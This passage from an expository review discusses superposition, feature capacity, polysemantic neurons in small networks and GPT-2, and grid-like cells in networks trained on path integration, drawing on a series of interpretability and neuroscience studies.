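But it doesn't make every property of the pentagon an adaptation. The neighbours' unwanted output of 0.14 raises the loss, and it is there because five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles or opposite to each other. Interference also makes networks more vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. Elhage and colleagues chose changes that would cause the largest possible errors, and found that as superposition formed, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to them. The vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training the networks to resist such changes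 reduced superposition, though only training against unreasonably large changes eliminated it. In the toy model, this weakness is a byproduct in the same sense as antagonism in T cells, because it follows from a useful arrangement without being useful itself.

### Dividing up the capacity

Most features in a real network differ in importance, so some should get more room than others. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured the room that a feature gets by its capacity:

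Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that belongs to it. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1/2 for each of two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

The best allocation follows a rule familiar from economics. Suppose a little extra capacity for feature A would lower the loss more than the same amount for feature B. Then moving some from B to A is an improvement. At the optimum no such move is left, which gives each feature one of three outcomes:

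- It has no capacity, because even the first bit would be worth more elsewhere.
- It has a full dimension, because even the last bit is worth more there than elsewhere.
- It has a fraction of a dimension, and a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature in this position.

Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a network whose neurons square their input and whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Whether features should share dimensions depends on their kurtosis k, the measure of extreme values used earlier for outlier channels. Features that are usually zero have high kurtosis. If k is 3 or less, sharing never reduces the loss, and each of the most important features gets its own dimension. If k is above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions.

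Suppose six features share three dimensions, and each is active a tenth of the time with a strength distributed uniformly around zero, which gives it a kurtosis of 18. If all six are equally important, each gets half a dimension. If one differs in importance from the other five, the formulas predict that it gets a full dimension once it is about 2.1 times as important as each of the others, and none once its importance falls below about 0.18 times theirs. Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with six features and three neurons, and the allocations agreed well with the predicted boundaries.

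However, different arrangements can use the same total capacity. In two dimensions, a square gives four features 1/2 of a dimension each, a pentagon gives five features 2/5 each, and a hexagon gives six features 1/3 each. All three use the full two dimensions, so finding that a network wastes no capacity does not explain why it has one of these shapes rather than another.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models use nearly all their capacity. It also proves that any network using all of its capacity must divide its features into groups that each cover their own dimensions evenly. The proof assumes full use of capacity, and the evidence for that assumption comes from observing trained networks.

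The size of these groups depends on the task. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with many equally important features, they found pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra in separate subspaces. In the squaring network of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share capacity form one large group. They suggest that small groups let a network adjust the lengths of its directions more freely, which helps in restoring a list but not in squaring. Correlations between features also matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the geometric limits do not predict which arrangement training produces. Explaining a particular shape therefore requires including the training objective and the statistics of the data.

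### Where training stops short of the optimum

Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient descent has trouble moving between arrangements in two dimensions. To get clean results, they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For another version of the model, with a ReLU on the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 networks for each one they displayed. This is a sensible way to find the optimum, but picking networks this way doesn't reveal how often training reaches it, and would make training seem to reach it more often than it does.

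In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues made one of five features rarer than the rest. A pentagon had the lowest loss until the other features were about 2.5 times as frequent as the rare one. At that point the loss curves crossed, and two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out, became the better arrangement. Some of the discarded runs had stopped at the worse arrangement, on either side of the crossing.

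Chen and colleagues found a clearer case with six features. A hexagon has a loss of 0.0482. A pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 if it ignores the sixth feature, or 0.0618 if it outputs a constant for that feature. They started 30 training runs close to a square. Most never moved from one known arrangement to another, and some went from a square to a pentagon. They started another 400 runs from a wide range of settings. They did not observe a network going from a pentagon to a hexagon in either experiment.

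One might suspect that the pentagon is the more sensible choice with limited data, since it is simpler. Chen and colleagues could check this with Bayesian statistics, which weighs an arrangement by how well it fits the data and by how many settings of the weights produce it. For n training examples, the preferred arrangement is approximately the one that minimizes

nL + λ log n + c

where λ measures the arrangement's complexity and c is a smaller correction that comes from assumptions about the weights. The pentagon has a λ of 7 and the hexagon has 8.5. The lower loss of the hexagon outweighs its complexity at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues drew random samples from the Bayesian distribution, the preference changed between 600 and 700. The runs that started near a square used 1,000 examples. By both standards the hexagon was better, so what explains a pentagon in those runs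 is where training started and which routes lead downhill from there.

Chen and colleagues chose the first set of starting points to make training pass through poor arrangements, so their experiments do not measure how often an ordinary random start leads to a hexagon. They also acknowledge that the move may be rare. Still, a hexagon is not a poor solution in the very sparse case. Someone could easily have inferred otherwise from Elhage and colleagues' passing remark that networks do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon.

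### How many features get represented

Two dimensions may be unusually difficult, and Elhage and colleagues report that models with even three are much easier to train. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. This allows too many arrangements to calculate the loss of each, so they assumed that r features have directions of equal length, that the rest have no direction, and that interference acts like random noise. They then calculated which r gives the lowest loss.

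An unrepresented feature costs the same however wide the network is, while the interference on a represented feature shrinks as the width grows. A narrow network therefore does best to leave some features out, and a wide one to represent them all. With n features, E of them active on average, the change comes at a width proportional to

E log(n/E)

The predicted number of represented features closely matched the number in trained networks across a range of widths, and the critical width grew with E as predicted. For this aggregate quantity, training seems to come close to the best the simplified theory allows.

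But the features in this experiment are interchangeable. In a narrow network, some have directions of ordinary length and others have directions of almost zero length, and swapping a represented feature with an unrepresented one would leave the loss unchanged. The optimum explains how many features the network represents, but the starting weights or the random data must determine which ones. The same is true of the frequencies in modular addition. When features differ in how often they occur, representing some lowers the loss more than representing others, and Guo and colleagues found that networks mostly represent the more frequent ones.

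The amount of superposition also depends on weight decay, a training setting unrelated to the features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy models with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and varied only the weight decay. The networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions when decay was strong, and many more when it was weak. With "negative" decay, which pulls each feature's vector towards length 1, they represented nearly every feature. At a given width, the networks with more superposition had lower loss.

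Weight decay may have shrunk a network's weaker directions during training, so little superposition does not show that the network's features are too dense for sharing dimensions to lower the loss. These experiments applied the decay directly to the weights, as in AdamW, so it cannot automatically be treated as part of the loss.

### A floor that random directions also reach

Nobody knows the true list of features in a large model, so researchers have looked for signs of efficient packing that they can measure from the directions alone. One is cross-talk. Suppose a linear readout estimates each feature's strength from the activations. Let Mᵢⱼ be the reading for feature i when only feature j is active, scaled so that Mᵢᵢ = 1. Cross-talk is the average of Mᵢⱼ² over all pairs of different features.

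With F features in d dimensions, cross-talk cannot fall below a certain floor. The readings all pass through d dimensions, so the matrix M has rank at most d. For any such matrix, the square of the sum of the diagonal is at most d times the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal sums to F, so the squared entries sum to at least F²/d. The diagonal accounts for F of that, and the remainder is spread over F(F − 1) pairs, which gives an average of at least

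(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For five features in two dimensions, the lower bound is 3/8, and the pentagon reaches it. Some researchers have treated closeness to this bound as evidence that training produces efficient arrangements.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, generated seven sets of random directions, matched in size to sets of directions from real models, and calculated the cross-talk of the best linear readout for each. The cross-talk was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the floor. These directions were untrained, so being near the floor cannot be evidence that training arranged a model's directions.

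The reason is that the floor only measures evenness. Each direction has a number called its leverage, hᵢ, which is large if the direction stands apart from the others and small if they crowd it. The leverages always add up to d, and the ratio of the best possible cross-talk to the floor is

d / (F(F − d)) × (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − F)

This ratio equals 1 exactly when all the leverages are equal. Random directions in a space of many dimensions overlap with each other almost equally, so the ratio is close to 1. It is slightly further from 1 in smaller spaces. Borobia and colleagues measured 1.0187 for 100 random features in 50 dimensions and 1.0049 for 400 in 200. Reaching the floor may therefore still be informative for a handful of features, but it means very little at the size of a language model.

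An even arrangement can also be useless. Borobia and colleagues point out that several features can share exactly the same direction and still have the lowest possible cross-talk. For example, take four features in two dimensions, with features 1 and 3 both pointing right and features 2 and 4 both pointing up. The cross-talk is 1/3, which is the minimum, yet nothing can tell feature 1 from feature 3. The square in the toy model also has a cross-talk of 1/3, but the features in each of its pairs point in opposite directions, so a ReLU can separate them. Cross-talk is the same in both cases because it squares the overlaps, which discards their sign.

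Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released matrices and found that the directions from real models were further from the floor than random ones. Twenty-four of the matrices came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into a large set of features with only a few active at once. The other 16 were the matrices through which a language model's neurons write to the residual stream.

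| Source of the directions | Cross-talk relative to the floor |
|---|---|
| Random directions, 7 sets | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| Released matrices, all 40 | 1.0055–1.2018 |
| Sparse autoencoders trained on an untrained model, 10 layers | 1.0038–1.0065 |

The comparison in the last row tests whether fitting a sparse autoencoder might make directions uneven regardless of what the model has learned. EleutherAI, a research group, had trained autoencoders in the same way on a small language model and on a copy of it with random weights. The autoencoders for the random copy were close to the floor, and those for the trained model were further from it in all ten layers. The unevenness therefore seems to reflect what the trained model represents, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

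These measurements do not establish that trained models pack their features badly. The floor treats all features alike, but a model that gives more room to frequent or important features should have uneven leverages, as the capacity account predicts. The measurements do not test that prediction because they use only the features' directions, not how often each feature occurs. The score is also affected by autoencoder features that are never active, even though these have no effect on what the autoencoder does.

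### One hundred functions with fifty neurons

Storing features is easier than computing with them. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a small network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. It receives 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest spread evenly between −1 and 1, and must apply a ReLU to each. A single neuron can do this for one input, so 50 neurons can handle half of the inputs perfectly.

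An input that the network ignores is positive half the time, and its average squared error is then 1/3, so it adds an average of 1/6, or about 0.167, to the loss each time it is active. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50 therefore has a baseline loss of 0.0833 per active input. The trained network had a lower loss than this baseline when its inputs were sparse. The natural explanation was that its neurons were computing in superposition, with each one helping to compute several functions.

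*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the advantage to something else. The original network uses a fixed matrix E to place its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carries them past the neurons, and the transpose of E reads them out. The network's target is x + ReLU(x), so the designers expected the residual connection to supply x and the neurons to supply ReLU(x).

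But random directions are not exactly perpendicular. The residual connection delivers EᵀEx, which is close to x but contains a little of every other active input. To reach the target, the neurons have to make up the difference:

x + ReLU(x) − EᵀEx = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the entries of M are small. Still, the neurons' actual task was to compute the 100 functions plus an unintended mixture of the inputs.

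Bhagat and colleagues tested whether this mixture mattered in several steps:

- They built a simpler network with no residual connection and trained it directly on ReLU(x) + Mx. It reproduced the original results, and it did so with a random M as well.
- They removed the mixture by setting M to zero. On sparse inputs the network no longer beat 0.0833.
- They varied the size of a random M. The loss fell as the entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, and rose again at larger sizes.
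- They trained a network with the mixture and then continued training on clean labels. The loss went straight back to the baseline.

The last step rules out a subtler defence of the original claim, that the mixture helped training find a clever way of computing all 100 functions, which the network could then keep. If so, the advantage should have lasted at least for a while on clean labels.

The weights also fit this account. M determines a 50-dimensional subspace, and the neurons read and write mostly within it. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network from M alone. It beat 0.0833 over a range of mixture sizes but did not do as well as the trained network, so they have not fully explained how the trained network works.

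The optimality model was wrong about what the loss rewarded. The figure of 0.0833 is correct for clean labels, but the network was solving a different problem, for which nobody had worked out the baseline. Its performance was real, and its neurons presumably did come to work as they do because this lowered the loss. Researchers risk the same mistake whenever they take a network's task from its designers' description instead of from the targets it received.

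### Changing the loss

Even without the mixture, 50 neurons may be able to compute 100 functions. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the average squared error (L²) to the average fourth power of the error (L⁴).

The change matters because fourth powers give large errors much more weight relative to small ones. For one error of 1 and 99 errors of zero, the squares add up to 1, as they do for 100 errors of 0.1, but the fourth powers add up to 1 for the first set and 0.01 for the second. Under L⁴, computing every function with mediocre accuracy can therefore give a much lower loss than computing only half of them perfectly.

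With L² loss, the network again learned only half the functions. With L⁴, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its L⁴ loss was about 1/28 that of a network that computes 50 functions perfectly. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect as 4. The earlier explanation could not apply here because the labels were now clean.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out the method. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, called a codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output layer roughly reverses the input layer and recovers which input produced the pattern. To test this, they took the activations that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of another input's codeword. In every case, the largest output then belonged to the second input. The design resembles one that theorists had already proposed for a related task, which makes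 it less likely that they were reading a pattern into the weights.

The exact codewords seem to matter little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed their own, choosing sets of neurons with little overlap, and described the resulting network with only three adjustable numbers. Its loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network, compared with 1.13 times when they used the trained network's codewords in the same three-number description. The L⁴ loss can explain why the codewords are short and overlap little, but apparently not why a given input has its particular six neurons.

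The trained network also consistently produces outputs that are too small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to a trade-off, because smaller outputs reduce the leakage into the many outputs that should be zero. That is plausible, but Gould and Lewontin complained about explanations like this, which use a trade-off to account for a defect. Giving less weight to errors on inactive outputs would test the explanation, because the network should then produce larger outputs if it is right.

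Borobia and colleagues found a similar difference between the two losses in small networks with half as many neurons as features. They measured how many features can be active at once before a linear rule can give the wrong answer about whether a particular feature is active. With 400 features and 200 neurons, the limit was typically eight after training with L⁴, six for random directions and one after training with L². By this measure, L⁴ training improved on random directions, although both sets of directions were within 1% of the cross-talk floor. The improvement shrank as the networks grew, from 42% with 50 neurons to 18% with 400.

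## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. This makes it hard for researchers to label each neuron with the one thing it detects. The usual explanation is that the network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so some features have to share a neuron. On this account, sharing lowers the loss.

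*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) offers another explanation, in which features come to share a neuron by chance because of the starting weights. Before training, one neuron may happen to respond slightly to both dogs and aeroplanes. Training then strengthens both responses, even if plenty of other neurons are free. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity and notes that a network could contain both kinds.

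On both accounts, the neuron came to respond to dogs and to aeroplanes because each response lowered the loss. The accounts differ on whether the loss also explains why both responses are in the same neuron.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) had earlier hinted that the starting point matters. In its small networks, changing the neurons' initial bias changed how many of them ended up responding to a single feature.

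### How two features end up in one neuron

A preliminary report by Lecomte's group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the accident in a model much like the toy model of superposition. The network passes n features through m hidden neurons and tries to reproduce them at the output. Since m is at least n, every feature could have its own neuron. The encoding of feature i is a list of m weights, Wᵢ, with one weight per neuron, and the network uses the same weights to read the feature back out. Only one feature is active at a time. The loss is

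L = Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|]

Each term exerts a force on the encoding:

- Feature benefit stretches the encoding towards length 1, which makes the feature's own output correct. It multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so large weights gain more than small ones.
- Interference pushes apart any two encodings less than 90° from each other.
- Regularization pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength, however large the weight is.

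Feature benefit and regularization together produce a winner-take-all dynamic. If we leave out interference and a constant factor, a weight of size w changes at the rate

dw/dt = (1 − |Wᵢ|²)(w − θ), where θ = λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²)

Weights above the threshold θ grow, and weights below it shrink to zero. As the encoding's length approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates larger and larger weights until only one is left. That weight usually belongs to the neuron that had the largest weight for the feature at the start. Frequencies compete in a similar way within a neuron that learns modular addition.

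Two features collide if the same neuron wins for both. If the neuron's weights for the two features have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the interference, as it does for opposite pairs in the toy model of superposition. Nothing pushes the features apart, so the neuron keeps both, with a positive activation for dogs and a negative one for aeroplanes. The report calls this a benign collision. In a malign collision, the weights have the same sign, and each feature produces output for the other. Training then pushes both weights towards zero, and at least one soon reaches it, so the neuron can no longer win for that feature.

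A benign collision does not raise the loss in this model. Each of the two encodings has a single weight close to 1 or −1, just as it would if each feature had its own neuron, so the errors and the penalty are the same. Loss reduction therefore cannot explain why the features share a neuron.

### Counting the accidents

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. For any pair, the chance that the same neuron has the largest starting weight for both is 1/m, and the two weights have opposite signs half the time. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore

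n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, this gives 65,536/4,096 = 16. The network has four times as many neurons as it needs, but about 16 of them should still end up with two features.

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest networks and 4 in the largest. The counts followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the formula has no adjustable numbers. The results also support a step the theory does not prove, that the neuron with the largest starting weight wins when all three forces act at once. As with genetic drift, we can predict how many cases there will be even though chance determines the individual ones.

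### When features occur together

In a comment on the report, a reader objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If dogs and aeroplanes appear in the same input, their opposite signs cancel. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if each feature were active independently and often enough.

The author who replied agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time, and agreed that someone should test this experimentally.

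The reply seems reasonable for rare features, because independent features that are seldom active are almost never active together. In the model, collisions should also last once they have formed, because separating the features requires one of them to gain weight on a spare neuron, and the first small step raises the loss. A small new weight ε adds to the penalty in proportion to ε, but it restores the lost output only in proportion to ε², because the signal passes through the same weight on the way in and on the way out. However, frequent co-occurrence could prevent collisions from forming early in training, when each encoding is spread over many neurons.

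The reader also asked why the model needs the penalty on activations. The author answered that without it, rotating all the encodings together would leave the loss unchanged, so asking what any single neuron represents would mean little. The report acknowledges that this penalty is not common in practice. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* adds that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

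The sign trick is harder to apply to language models. GPT-2's neurons have almost no negative activations, so two features can't share a neuron by using opposite signs. The report suggests that sharing could be harmless for other reasons. For example, two features might never occur in the same context, and later layers could use the context to tell which one is present.

### Adding neurons and changing the seed

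If a shortage of neurons is the only cause, polysemantic neurons should no longer be necessary once there are as many neurons as features. If they arise by accident, their number falls only in inverse proportion to the total number of neurons. A network with a million features and a million neurons would have about 250,000 polysemantic neurons, and one with the same features and ten million neurons would still have about 25,000. To reduce the expected number to one, the network would need n²/4 neurons, where n is the number of features, or 250 billion in this example.

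The report proposes a remedy for accidental polysemanticity that takes less compute. One could duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and train a bit longer. Each copy might then specialize in one feature, though the report does not test this.

In a related intervention, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025, *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*) split each neuron into several with fewer connections, which gave the network more neurons but the same number of nonzero weights. On tasks built from logical clauses, measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, especially where many features had shared neurons. Wider networks with the same number of nonzero weights also did better at classifying images.

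Separating features in a benign collision would not improve accuracy, so these gains suggest that much of the sharing was harmful, as the shortage account implies. But accidental sharing can also be harmful if training gets stuck in a poor arrangement. The splitting also made the connections sparser, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that random splits worked almost as well as splits designed around the task.

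Retraining the network with a different seed also tests the accident account. If the account is right, the second run should produce about as many polysemantic neurons as the first, but different pairs of features should share them. With 1,024 neurons, a given pair has a 1 in 2,048 chance of sharing a neuron again, so probably none of the 16 pairs would recur.

The shortage account allows the pairs to differ between runs or to recur. If the features are interchangeable, all pairings are equally good, and the seed determines which one the network learns. If some features rarely occur together, pairing those raises the loss least, and the same pairs may recur. Finding the same pairs in every run would therefore be evidence against accident, but finding different pairs would be compatible with both accounts.

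### Neurons across five training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. From each of these correlations, they subtracted the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. A neuron counted as universal if the difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5.

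Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model met this standard, and about 4% of those in the small one. These universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. For example, one was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma. Universal neurons were mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a detector for a single feature. The activations of the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve, which is what a mixture of many unrelated signals would produce.

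So the neurons that look polysemantic are mostly the ones without a counterpart in other runs. This fits the accident account, but it also fits a shortage if many arrangements are equally good. A third possibility involves neither accident nor shortage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a network can give every feature its own perpendicular direction and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions do not line up with the neurons. For example, two features pointing at 45° to a pair of neurons would each activate both.

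If accidental sharing is harmless, the neurons without counterparts might matter less to the network. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, report that zeroing the universal neurons in small GPT-2 models changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The others make up about 94% of the neurons, so the result is very surprising and should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

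### One word with two meanings

Some neurons may look polysemantic only because researchers have counted one feature as two. A neuron that is active for both lending banks and river banks may be detecting the word "bank" rather than combining finance with geography. Gould and Lewontin had a similar worry about treating the chin as a separate trait.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much this matters in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They took 407 words with at least two distinct meanings and compared neuron activations between pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair used the same word or different words, with the same meaning or different meanings.

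In all nine models, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa expressed the difference between these two similarities as a fraction of the full range, which runs from different words with different meanings to the same word with the same meaning. In GPT-2, this fraction fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form mattered most before the network had disambiguated the word.

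They then applied a standard polysemanticity score to GPT-2. Among pairs of inputs that activated the same neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word. That figure covers only their set of ambiguous words, so it does not mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are word detectors. When they corrected the score for word form, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer lost the label. The average across layers was 10.4%. The correction is conservative because it considers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

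Sparse autoencoders did not remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of their features active on these words responded about equally to both meanings, and an autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. But a feature can respond equally to both meanings of a word without detecting the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is a feature that responds about equally to both meanings of 232 words and is active on almost half of all inputs. They describe it as encoding word form, but a feature that broad can hardly identify any particular word. Some of the 18% to 36% may therefore have little to do with either words or meanings.

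### Overlaps that recur in other models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They selected pairs of features whose descriptions had little in common but whose directions overlapped in both models. One pair linked locations with data types in programming languages.

Two small models have so many pairs of features that some overlaps will coincide by chance. A better test is whether the shared overlaps predict anything about a third model. Gong and colleagues found that they predicted behaviour in larger Llama and Gemma models, where activating one feature of a pair shifted the model's predictions towards the other. When they activated features through the text of the prompt, the effects were modest, usually a few percentage points more than with random text, and several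 kinds of feature showed no clear transfer.

If the overlaps were accidents of the random seed, even modest transfer would be unexpected, because these models had different starting weights, sizes and architectures. Gong and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the view that polysemanticity is incidental. This is right for the overlaps that transfer, but those overlaps differ in kind from the sharing in Lecomte and colleagues' model. Gong and colleagues selected features whose directions point partly the same way. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, such features interfere with each other, and training tends to remove the interference. The accidental cases that survive have opposite signs.

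The transfer does not establish a shortage either, because the features may be related in ways that their descriptions miss. When Gong and colleagues asked language models to look for indirect associations, at least one model found a plausible link in 27.7% of the shared pairs. They suggest, for example, that Beethoven might overlap with frustration because texts about him discuss his deafness. If two features tend to occur in the same texts, different networks could learn similar overlaps from the data.

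*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment that supports this idea. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks independently and designed attacks, which changed inputs to fool one network by exploiting its overlapping directions. The share of successful attacks that also fooled another network rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the inputs increasingly determined how the directions were arranged. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In these small networks, the overlaps came from a shortage of dimensions, and the data determined which directions overlapped.

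### How much each cause explains

Nobody yet knows what share of the polysemantic neurons in a large language model comes from a shortage of neurons and what share from accident. The formula n²/4m cannot provide an estimate, because the number of features is unknown and the formula assumes at least as many neurons as features. Word form is the only cause with a rough figure. It accounts for 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, which is a lower bound.

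Some quantitative evidence suggests that language models are short of dimensions. The squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so if interference is the main source of loss, the loss should fall roughly in proportion to 1/m as models get wider. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Liu, Liu and Gore compared open language models and found that the loss fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. However, they treated each token as a feature and analyzed only the final layer, which turns activations into predictions. They did not examine the neurons in the middle of the network, where researchers usually look for polysemanticity.

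The direct evidence that features share neurons by accident comes from small networks whose features are known. Gurnee and colleagues' results are compatible with accidental sharing in GPT-2, but their comparison does not identify which features share each neuron, so it cannot show whether the same pairs recur. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether one can distinguish accidental from necessary sharing by examining only the trained network. Training the same language model at several widths, with several seeds for each, would be more informative if researchers could reliably match features between runs.

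## Grid-like cells in networks trained to navigate

Neuroscientists also use trained networks to explain brains. They train a network on a task an animal has to solve, and if its units come to resemble the animal's neurons, they infer that the animal has such neurons because those neurons solve the task well. The best-known example concerns grid cells, and researchers have argued about it for years.

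### Cells that fire on a lattice

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region that sends signals to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any of a set of places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Place cells, in the hippocampus, usually fire at only one place or a few. Grid cells come in groups called modules. All the lattices in a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

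Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, as a person might when crossing a dark room. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review strong evidence that grid cells are used for path integration. In one experiment, removing a type of receptor from the region disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration. The shifted lattices make position easy to update. If one cell in a module is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to activate is the one whose lattice lies a step further north, and this is true at every place where the first cell fires.

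This explains how a brain could use grid cells, but other codes can also support path integration. Researchers studied trained networks to find out why brains use the grid code.

### Three networks

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to report an animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. A recurrent network's activity at each moment feeds into the next, so it can keep a running total of the animal's movements. Training also penalized large weights and high activity. Some units developed grid-like firing patterns, and Cueva and Wei concluded that grid cells may be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently".

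However, the networks' grids were mostly rectangular in a square arena, whereas real grid cells fire in hexagonal patterns. Cueva and Wei suggested that laboratory rats had probably experienced enclosures of other shapes, and that rats raised in a single square one might develop square grids. This preserves the explanation by adding an assumption, though a testable one.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal grids in a more complex network that had to output the activity of simulated place cells. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found that the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. They obtained much more regular hexagons in a simpler network by preventing its units from having negative activity and giving each simulated place cell an inhibitory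 surround, so that the cell's target activity was high at the centre of its field and negative in a ring around it.

| Target for each place cell | Constraint | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bump | none | square |
| Bump with surround | none | irregular |
| Bump with surround | no negative activity | hexagonal |

Sorscher and colleagues found these patterns in three architectures and presented their theory as an explanation of why hexagonal grids are so common in circuits that path-integrate. But one of the three was a simple feedforward network, with the constraint applied to its weights instead of its activity. It received no movement signals and did no path integration, which suggested that something else was producing the hexagons.

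### How the target sets the pattern

Sorscher and colleagues first set out the theory in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. It concerns the network's last step, when it must reproduce the place-cell targets from its units' activity. Any pattern across the floor is a sum of waves, which look like parallel stripes. With limited activity, the units reproduce the targets most accurately by representing the waves that contribute most to them.

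Suppose the target at distance r from a place cell's centre is

e^(−r²/2σ²) − a·e^(−r²/4σ²)

where σ is the width of the bump and a is the strength of the surround. The contribution of waves with frequency k is then proportional to

e^(−u) − 2a·e^(−2u), where u = σ²k²/2

With no surround (a = 0), this is largest at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity, although the walls of a small room can still favour a square pattern. With a = 1/2, it is zero at k = 0 and peaks at u = ln 2, which corresponds to stripes about 5.3σ apart. This spacing is proportional to σ and is 64 cm when σ is 12 cm. With a = 1, the uniform component is the largest again and the pattern should disappear.

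The surround selects a frequency but not a direction, so without further constraints many combinations of waves are equally good, which accounts for the irregular patterns. Banning negative activity favours some combinations over others. Waves go below zero, so a unit has to add constant activity to compensate, and constant activity carries no information about position. Two perpendicular waves of height 1 add up to −2 at their lowest, so the unit has to add 2, and only 20% of its average squared activity then comes from the part that varies with position. Three waves at 60° to one another, which form a hexagonal lattice, can be arranged so that their sum never goes below −1.5. The unit then needs to add only 1.5, and the varying part contributes 40%.

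### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often training networks on path integration produces grid-like cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 m wide, varying the architecture, activation function, optimizer, targets and seed. They counted a network as successful if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. They focused on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have made grids more common.

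Most networks learned to path-integrate, and few developed grids. The choice of target made most of the difference:

- Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or plain bumps did not develop grids.
- Grids appeared with a particular target that has a surround, the "difference of softmaxes". It did not improve path integration.
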